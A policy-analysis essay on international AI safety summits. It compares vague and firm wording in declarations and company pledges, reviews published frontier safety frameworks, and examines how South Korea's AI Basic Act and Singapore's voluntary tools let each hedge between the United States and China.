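Critics saw the long list of endorsers as a bad sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". In an AFP report carried in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), she argued that American support in particular showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that delegates had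 discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors" but that neither topic appeared in the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to develop them into binding law.

The hosts were right that there was a consensus, but it was about sharing the benefits of AI. The number of endorsers is very weak evidence of agreement on safety, because the text left out the points on which they were likely to disagree.

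### Did the forum lead to precision?

Four summits have been held and a fifth is planned, so a forum exists, but it is less clear that the shared text created it. The UK Government (2023) announced the "world-first agreement" and the next summit hosts together on the first day at Bletchley, when the countries had already gathered. Since then, governments have treated attending and signing as separate decisions. The United States refused to sign the Paris text but sent a delegation to New Delhi a year later, while China endorsed the New Delhi text after barely taking part. Still, a public quarrel over wording at the first summit might have ended the series, and a loose text avoided that risk.

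There is less support for the claim that forums become more precise. At Bletchley, participants raised several ambitious ideas and agreed to return to them at later summits:

- turning voluntary commitments into law or regulation
- treating some models as dangerous until their developers prove them safe
- having governments test models early in training as well as before and after release
- setting standards for how often a model may fail or behave unexpectedly

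None of these ideas appears in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) named agreement on risk thresholds as a key next step for the summits, but the New Delhi text doesn't mention thresholds. Three years after Bletchley, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still described the results of the first three summits as "voluntary outcomes". Supporters of vague agreements often cite the ozone negotiations, but those moved from a general convention to detailed limits in only two years.

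The summits did produce some precision outside their declarations. Countries at Bletchley backed a shared report on the science of AI safety, and more than 90 experts worked on the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Brookings found the 2026 edition "notably concrete" about testing models and reducing risks, and the report also covered thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At Seoul, companies made more specific promises than governments had, and governments began to link their safety institutes. So the summits have produced better evidence and some company pledges, while the governments' own declarations have become vaguer about safety. This may change, but the argument for ambiguity needs declarations to become more specific over time, and so far they have done the opposite.

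### Breadth and depth

Political scientists have a more general explanation for why large groups agree on weak texts, which compares an agreement's breadth (how many states join) with its depth (how much it requires of them). *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty by carrying on as before. The paper compares such a state to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy music.

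Deeper agreements are also harder to enforce. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of much more than 37%. The AI summits have no penalties, so by this reasoning countries would keep only shallow promises made there.

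In later work, the same three scholars argued that agreements that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit for all members. If all eleven join, the limit will be the one that the middle state, the sixth most willing, prefers. If only the five most willing join, they will adopt the stricter limit that the third most willing prefers, but the other six states will have no limit.

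Gilligan objects that this trade-off depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. If an agreement can set different levels for different states, reluctant members can join without weakening what the others do. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let countries keep different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. It came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82% of the world's CFCs, the main chemicals at issue. The trade agreement GATT also began with broad membership, and its early members included India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries.

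The Bletchley wording on national circumstances resembles the flexibility of the Montreal Protocol, whose members had different levels of commitment. Outsiders could check those levels, whereas each government at Bletchley could choose its own and didn't have to disclose it.

A shallow agreement with many members may still achieve more in total than a deep one with few, as the economist Scott Barrett has argued about environmental treaties. Whether it does depends on which countries would stay out of the deep one, as a small invented example shows.

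Suppose two frontier states will accept AI safety rules only up to a strictness of 1, while eight middle powers will accept up to 4. All ten would sign a mild text, but only the eight middle powers would sign a strict one. A third option, following Gilligan, sets a different level for each group. The last column gives the two frontier states 90% of the weight and the eight middle powers 10% between them, in line with the American and Chinese share of AI computing power.

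| Text | Signatories | Counting states equally | Weighted by share of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (4 for all) | 8 middle powers | 8 × 4 = 32 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Mild (1 for all) | All 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Mixed (4 for middle powers, 1 for frontier states) | All 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

If all states count equally, the strict text scores 32 and the mild one 10. When states are weighted by their share of frontier AI, the mild text scores 1 and the strict one 0.4. To match the mild text's weighted score, the middle powers would need a quarter of the total weight, or would have to accept a strictness of 10 instead of 4. As Gilligan argues, the mixed text scores higher than both by either measure.

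The weights are debatable. For the middle powers, 10% may be too high, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, or too low, if middle powers' laws can bind foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens.

The result depends even more on whether the mild text changes what its signatories do. Suppose that without signing, the frontier states would have reached a strictness of 1 anyway and the middle powers would have done nothing. By Downs and colleagues' definition, the frontier states' signatures then add no depth, and the mild text's score falls from 1 to 0.1, a quarter of the strict text's score. The Bletchley Declaration looks closer to this case, because neither Washington nor Beijing had to change a policy to endorse it.

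## What the Seoul summit promised and what was delivered

The Seoul summit, held six months after Bletchley, is a better test of whether wording affects conduct. Over two days in May 2024, governments and companies issued four texts on advanced AI, some much more precise than others. Ministers and companies set themselves the same deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, so we can compare what each group had done by then.

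### Four texts in two days

None of the texts is legally binding, and they differ mainly in how much an outsider could check.

| Text | Signatories | Most specific promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | To "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research | None |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science | The same leaders | An "ambition" to develop an international network | None |
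| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before Paris, as an "ambition" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below its thresholds | Paris summit, for the framework |

The leaders promised almost nothing that anyone could hold them to. The Statement of Intent, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists joint work that "may include" monitoring AI incidents, sharing information about models "as appropriate" and building common tests "where appropriate". Because of this wording, a government could do none of these things without breaking a commitment.

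Ministers went a little further. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. But a middle power that hosts no frontier developer has no such models to evaluate.

### How a plan became a red line

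The governments' most specific promise is in paragraph W3 of the Ministerial Statement. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

The British government described the plan in firmer terms the same day. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, saying that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk", although the article noted that the statement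 "lacked specificity".

A red line also implies that somebody has to stop there, whereas the ministers' thresholds were only meant to mark where risks would become severe without safeguards. The ministers did not specify what should happen when a model crossed one. The companies did promise to stop in some circumstances, and the phrase may have come from their pledge. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, had used the phrase the day before to welcome that pledge.

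No shared thresholds seem to have followed. Neither the Paris statement, which came out when the proposals were due, nor the New Delhi Declaration a year later contains any. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, which would have kept the promise, because ministers had not committed to publishing or adopting anything. So an outsider can't establish that the ministers broke it.

Ministers had good reasons for caution. They acknowledged in the same paragraph that they needed more data on some of the risks, and a threshold set too early could have been badly wrong. But leaving the thresholds open also carries a risk. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players don't know where the danger point lies, their contributions collapse, even among those who want to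 cooperate, because each expects less from the others. Companies racing each other towards an undefined danger point may be in a similar position.

### The companies' pledge

The companies agreed to much more. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, they promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The 
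signatories also said it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

The promise to publish is a fully explicit commitment because anyone can check whether the document is out on the day it is due. The promise to halt is harder to check. Each company chose its own thresholds, had to consult its home government only "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why, and this permission covered the paragraph containing the promise to halt.

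The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stressed the geographic spread of the sixteen signatories, which included Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the leading American developers. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). Persuading this many foreign companies to sign was an achievement in itself for two middle-power hosts.

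#### Who published

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six others had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

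The pledge required more than publishing a document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which frameworks contained each of the main elements. Combining its lists shows that the number of matching frameworks falls quickly as more elements are included.

| What the company had done by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the pledge | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
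| Included capability thresholds in it | 9 |
| Also included conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

The last six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere, a Canadian company, had neither thresholds nor conditions for halting. South Korea co-hosted the summit, but neither of its signatories fully met the pledge. Naver had no capability thresholds, and Samsung had no framework for severe risks. All three Chinese signatories were among the companies that published nothing.

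Many companies were also late. xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and finished its framework in August 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy published the group's press release as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), nine days after the summit opened.

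The pledge could account for at most ten of the twelve companies' first frameworks, because at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had adopted their policies in 2023. Some of those ten might have come out anyway, since rivals had already published theirs and regulators were starting to take an interest. Still, it is hard to believe that so many companies, including several far from the frontier, would have written one within about fifteen months without a shared promise and a deadline.

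#### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the low marks.

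These grades call for caution because the researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard and assessed documents, not what companies do. They also gave lower marks for "may" than for "will", so a low grade partly reflects vague wording. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Other reviewers have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put the two almost level.

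They found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The companies tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without stating what would count, although they had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. The median score was 6% on safeguards against loss of control, a danger that ministers had singled out.

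Some of the best provisions came from companies outside the leading group, such as G42's promise of annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can promise to halt there while giving up almost nothing. The same is true of a government with no frontier developer, which is one reason to give less weight to the strictness of what some middle powers sign.

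#### Promises that weakened

Several companies later loosened their wording. xAI's draft committed the company to external testing of its safeguards, but the final version did not. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by the example of AI that doubled the pace of AI research. It replaced this with AI that accelerates research "substantially", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for these changes.

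Anthropic's change was more important. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version without a promise to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

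It is arguable whether this broke the Seoul pledge. Anthropic had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and it has largely withdrawn that promise now that it will no longer pause on its own. But signatories could change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. It then revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered external review of its risk reports. The company therefore kept the procedural part of the pledge, to publish a policy and explain any changes, but gave up the part that would have restricted it most.

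Mengesha offers a plausible explanation for this pattern. Fixed triggers expose a company's trade-offs and limit its managers' discretion, while ambiguity preserves its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A voluntary pledge does little to change those incentives. The frameworks have still mattered, because lawmakers in the EU and California later made them part of binding rules.

### The network of institutes

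The leaders' "ambition" to build a network had no deadline, but they acted on it within six months. Ten members, including South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Canada, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They first jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models, and by mid-2025 they were testing AI agents. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

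This is the best evidence from Seoul in favour of loose wording. Governments did not need an exact promise to do what most of them already wanted to do, and each could take part as far as its budget allowed. The network also had a much easier task than the one in paragraph W3, because its members could compare testing methods without agreeing on what result should stop a release.

### Firm and flexible wording in human rights

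Stronger evidence on wording comes from outside AI. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines the Paris Principles, a set of non-binding UN guidelines from 1991 on how a country should design a national human rights institution. Such an institution is an independent public body that typically investigates abuses and advises on new laws.

In research of this kind, it is usually hard to tell whether firm wording makes states keep their promises, because negotiators tend to save firm wording for promises that are easy to keep. The Paris Principles largely avoid this problem because governments had almost no opportunity to soften the parts they disliked. Representatives of only four national institutions drafted the text, at a three-day workshop that many governments had not bothered to attend. The UN General Assembly then endorsed it unchanged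 in 1993, without a vote.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions in 107 countries had when they were set up. The drafters had treated the safeguards in three ways:

- They recommended eight firmly, such as the power to start an investigation without waiting for a complaint.
- They recommended nine flexibly, using vague terms, options or conditions. One was the power to compel evidence.
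- They left out five, such as protecting officials from dismissal without cause.

Before the Principles, existing institutions had similar shares of the firmly and flexibly worded safeguards, averaging 63% and 64% respectively. Experts surveyed later rated the two groups almost equally difficult to introduce. They considered the firm ones slightly more important, which suggests that the drafters did not reserve firm wording for trivial items.

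How firmly the drafters recommended a safeguard mattered. Among countries that created an institution after 1991, the estimated probability of including a safeguard was 55% if the drafters had left it out and 74% if they had recommended it firmly. A flexible recommendation made no detectable difference compared with leaving the safeguard out.

A comparison with older institutions suggests that flexible wording might even do harm. The table gives the estimated probability of having each safeguard for institutions set up before the Principles and for those set up after.

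| Countries | Firmly recommended | Flexibly recommended |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% → 78% | 65% → 58% |
| Democracies | 65% → 76% | 65% → 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% → 81% | 64% → 44% |

Authoritarian states adopted more of the firmly worded safeguards and far fewer of the flexible ones. Linos and Pegram argue that these governments wanted credit for having an institution but feared a powerful one, so they concentrated on the features that outsiders could easily check. This result is more tentative than the first because different countries acted before and after 1991, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

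Chile's debate over its institution, created in 2009, shows how this can happen. Most Latin American institutions could receive complaints from individuals, but the Principles recommended this power without requiring it. A government minister argued that it was therefore "not indispensable", and the Chilean institution did not get it. Human rights advocates ended up arguing against a strict reading of the international standard because the regional custom was stronger. The weak recommendation may have done more harm here than having no recommendation at all.

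These results seriously challenge, but do not refute, the general assumption among supporters of vague AI declarations that a soft promise is better than silence. Linos and Pegram thought the finding on flexible wording might not apply to agreements that states had negotiated more fully. They also found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have set up institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser, so firmness may have reduced participation.

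### Why Seoul is weaker evidence

At Seoul, companies made a firm promise to publish and mostly kept it, while ministers made a flexible promise about thresholds that has produced little. This resembles the same pattern, but the comparison is less direct than the one the Paris Principles allow between provisions of a single text addressed to the same governments. The firm and flexible promises at Seoul came from different people attempting different things.

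A company can write a safety framework alone in a few months and decide what goes in it. Ministers from 27 countries would have had to agree on an unsettled scientific question. They may well have chosen loose wording because they expected to fail, in which case exact wording would have led to a missed deadline rather than a set of thresholds. Companies could also win the trust of customers and regulators by publishing, and two of them had already done the work, while few voters would have noticed if the ministers' proposals never appeared. In the meantime, the United States had elected a president who was much less interested in AI safety.

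Comparing promises within the company pledge removes some of these differences, because the signatories are the same. Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, which was the easiest promise to check. Only six frameworks had thresholds and full conditions for halting, and none scored well on making the limits verifiable. This is consistent with Linos and Pegram's account, in which signatories concentrate on what outsiders can see. But publishing a framework takes a few months of staff time, while halting a model could cost a company billions of dollars, so the companies might have done the same even if the wording had been more exact.

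## Keeping one's position open: South Korea and Singapore

Hedging, or keeping one's alignment open, has to be judged by how individual governments behave rather than by the wording of the summit texts. South Korea and Singapore are good cases to compare because both depend heavily on the United States and China. In domestic policy, however, South Korea has passed a binding law on advanced AI, while Singapore relies on voluntary guidance.

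### Tran's argument for staying uncommitted

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the political scientist Ha-Chi Tran makes one of the fullest arguments that uncommitted states can gain influence over AI. The argument starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect an advanced model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and reading them does not reveal why a model gave a particular answer. In a well-known example, a model classified huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Tools for explaining such decisions work only after the model has made them, and two tools can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Companies and governments also have reasons to keep models closed, since openness may slow them down, expose trade secrets or give away a military advantage.

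Regulators therefore have to judge the process around a model instead of the model. Tran compares this to regulating medicines. Officials approve drugs that nobody fully understands, because the drugs have passed clinical trials and their makers must keep reporting problems. For AI, the equivalents are certificates, audits and incident reports, and trust depends on whoever runs these checks.

The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. Tran argues that a third state with good engineers and working relations with both could do the verification, and so gain influence over rules it has no power to impose. She calls such a country a "technological swing state".

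These states also have reason to delay because they don't know whose technology or rules will prevail, and an early mistake could leave them with incompatible standards or without access to chips. Tran therefore describes their ambiguity as "optimization under uncertainty rather than indecision".

The weakest step in Tran's argument is the inference that demand for neutral checks gives influence to the states that might supply them. None of Tran's cases includes an American or Chinese decision that rested on a Korean or Singaporean certificate. The argument also supports less vagueness than it first seems to, because an auditor with vague criteria is of little use. A state that wants this role can be vague about its geopolitical alignment but has to be exact about its methods.

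### Delaying a choice and choosing by task

Tran separates South Korea's approach, "delay and hedging", from Singapore's "selective alignment".

| | Delay and hedging | Selective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | South Korea | Singapore |
| What the government does | Puts off firm choices between the great powers and keeps its ties with both | Makes separate agreements with different partners on particular tasks |
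| Source of influence | Chip production that both powers need | Data cables, data centres, cybersecurity and trusted standards |
| Cost of changing course | High, because chip factories are expensive and hard to move | Lower, because software and standards are easier to adapt |

Her third case, India, tries to change what the negotiations are about, for example by presenting AI as a matter of economic development.

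Selective alignment, like hedging in general, doesn't require vague wording. Singapore can make each agreement precise and leave open only which side it would take in a crisis, so its success would not be evidence that vague promises work.

### South Korea between two chip markets

South Korea is the second-largest semiconductor producer and makes most of the world's memory chips. According to Tran, more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. But South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and its chipmakers need American equipment. A clear break with either country would seriously harm South Korea.

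In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions threatened factories that Samsung and SK Hynix, two Korean companies, already ran there. The South Korean government negotiated waivers that let both companies keep sending American equipment to their Chinese plants without a licence for each shipment. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they gave the companies time to move investment before having to make an irreversible choice.

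Washington decided how much time South Korea had. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, and at the end of that year it replaced them with approvals that must be renewed annually. South Korea had also gained the most favoured status under American rules on AI chip exports in early 2025, but Washington rescinded those rules within months.

How long a middle power can hedge may depend mostly on how the great powers treat AI. The AI Frontiers commentary *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) contrasts two possible worlds. If the great powers sell AI like oil, a middle power with enough income can buy from both. If they guard it like a weapon, a middle power has to pick a patron and prove that it can keep the technology from leaking.

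The United States moved towards the second of these worlds in June 2026, when it placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time, as Nam reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Ha's answer was to keep building Korean models. That would reduce the country's dependence on both powers, but it is slow and expensive, and a policy of waiting does not get the models built.

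### The AI Basic Act

While hedging on chips, South Korea wrote one of the most explicit AI laws outside the EU. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

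Most of the Act, 80–90% by Korean lawmakers' estimate, promotes the AI industry (Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The rest places duties on three kinds of system: generative AI, "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and the most powerful models. Officials called the duties for the most powerful models a legislative first (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026).

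#### Duties for the most powerful models

These duties apply only to a system that meets three tests at once, which 윤 set out in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026):

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could pose a grave risk to people's basic rights.

The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks, and monitor it continuously. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, draft rules from September 2025 would require the operator to report to the ministry within three months of confirmation and every year after that. The operator would also have to report within a month of any major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

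The law also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. A foreign company with no office in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives two alternative thresholds, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or an average of a million daily users in the country.

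Only the first of the three tests is precise. Officials believed in January 2026 that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three, though American developers had probably trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by then. If so, those models were exempt because of the vaguer tests, and an outsider would have struggled to predict that from the text alone.

Critics have focused on the compute threshold. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* points out that it is ten times the EU's and argues that very few models will ever reach it. But the threshold is the same as California's, and each generation of frontier models has tended to use more computing power than the last. A ministry that doesn't want to apply the law could probably rely on its vague tests for longer than on the threshold.

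#### Penalties and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Jie reported that the ministry would fine only companies that ignored an order to correct a violation, and that there are no criminal penalties. For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. Lee compares the Korean maximum with the EU AI Act's highest fine of €35 million, which is about 2,000 times as large, and doubts that the Korean fine would matter to most medium-sized or large companies.

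Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it would neither investigate companies nor fine them except after serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. It had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The law has therefore bound companies since January 2026, but mostly without enforcement. The grace period can't end before January 2027, and officials have said they might extend it.

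#### Confusion over high-impact AI

Businesses have had more trouble with the rest of the Act. Its definition of high-impact AI lists ten fields, from nuclear safety to student assessment, and lets the government add others by decree. By late September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The government is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and plans to publish the new version by mid-2027, as 서울신문 reported in *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

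Some of this confusion comes from a deliberate change of direction. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the ministry first modelled the law on the EU's, then narrowed it through detailed rules instead of asking parliament to amend it. The original aim was to protect everyone an AI system affects. Under the narrower rules, developers mainly protect their "users", who include large businesses that may control a system more closely than its developer does. Park advises other countries to get flexibility from international industry standards, which experts can update, and to keep the law clear about who owes what to whom.

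### Can a state that hedges be explicit in law?

South Korea's record suggests that a country can pass an AI safety law without siding with the United States or China. The Act applies the same three tests to American and Chinese models, and companies can comply without the South Korean government choosing a side. Tran argues that the law is itself part of the country's hedging, because having its own safety rules makes South Korea more independent and more credible in international forums.

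But how far this can go has not yet been tested, because the Act's threshold covers no existing model and so gives neither Washington nor Beijing much to object to. South Korea has left to enforcement much of the flexibility that other governments put into their wording, so the ministry can be stricter or more lenient without changing the text. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said the law had passed because "we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". Vague declarations are usually defended in a similar way, although the Act at least has duties and a numerical threshold to build on.

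Industrial policy explains South Korea's light enforcement at least as well as diplomatic hedging does. Officials mostly justified the grace period by the burden on Korean businesses, and in a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Park also stresses the government's ambition to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

The government's spending supports this explanation. It plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). With so little safety funding, officials would find it hard to check a frontier developer's reports even if they wanted to.

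Some Korean politicians want firmer rules. Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, while others would loosen the labelling rules. In November, Ha promised that the presidential council would set a common direction for ministries to follow in their own AI laws, so that businesses could predict what rules were coming (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*).

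A stronger test would be for the ministry to end the grace period and apply the duties to a leading American model. If it did so over Washington's objections, South Korea would show that a hedging state can keep an explicit commitment even when doing so harms its other interests.

### Singapore's voluntary tools

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government published the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in 2019 and a version for generative AI in 2024. On 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's Act took effect, it published guidance on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with some independence. The guidance advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to make particular people accountable for it, but they are not legally required to follow it.

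Singapore has also built software to help companies follow its advice. AI Verify, from 2022, lets companies test their systems against a set of principles, and Project Moonshot, from 2024, does a similar job for large language models. AI Verify reports how a system performed but does not set a pass mark, so each company decides whether the result is good enough. Singapore is therefore fairly precise about how to measure a risk but leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

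Its diplomacy follows the same pattern. In April 2025, less than three months after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, Singapore hosted more than 100 contributors to AI safety research from 11 countries, including people from leading American developers and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The document is more technical than any summit declaration, but it was easier to agree on because its contributors spoke as experts and no government promised to fund the research or to restrict a model in response.

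Singapore has been willing to sign agreements with other middle powers as a government. In November 2024 it agreed with Britain to cooperate on safety research, share information and work towards common standards. In June 2026 its standards agency joined those of South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada in a plan to develop shared testing methods and certification guidelines. Jhoo (2026) reported in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* that the agencies would feed this work into the main international committee on AI standards. Singapore is the only one of the five countries that is not a formal American ally.

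Singapore deals with each great power separately. In 2023, American and Singaporean officials mapped AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, onto the US government's guide to managing AI risk, so that a company could use one set of tests for both. Singapore has also held a regular dialogue on digital policy with China since 2024, and neither arrangement required it to give up the other.

Tran shows that industry groups have adopted Singapore's 2019 framework as a template. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than she claims when she concludes that Singapore's frameworks have become indispensable. She bases this conclusion partly on how much of Southeast Asia's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres. But a company can route data through Singapore without caring about its certificates, and Tran gives no example of a frontier developer that delayed or changed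 a model because of them.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a government has to choose between American and Chinese AI standards and doesn't know which will prevail. If it commits now, it gains 10 for a right choice and loses 10 for a wrong one. At even odds, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

If the government waits until the winner is clear, it can always join the right side, but it gains only 6 because it joins late. That is still better than committing early, which is worth 0. Committing early would be worth more only if the government were more than 80% sure of the winner.

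This is roughly Tran's reasoning about South Korea, but it leaves out any harm that occurs during the wait. If committing now would also bring in a safety rule that averts an expected loss of 8, then waiting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and committing is worth 0, so committing is the better choice.

The calculation changes again if the government can adopt the safety rule without joining either side.

| Choice | Result of the choice of standards | Harm that the rule would have averted | Total |
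|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to one side and adopt its safety rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait on both | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Adopt a safety rule now and wait on the choice of side | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The best option is to avoid siding with either great power while making explicit commitments on safety. South Korea's Act suggests that this is legally possible, since a government can regulate all large models without favouring those of either power. It may be harder in practice if the rule depends on help from one of them, such as access to a company's unreleased models.

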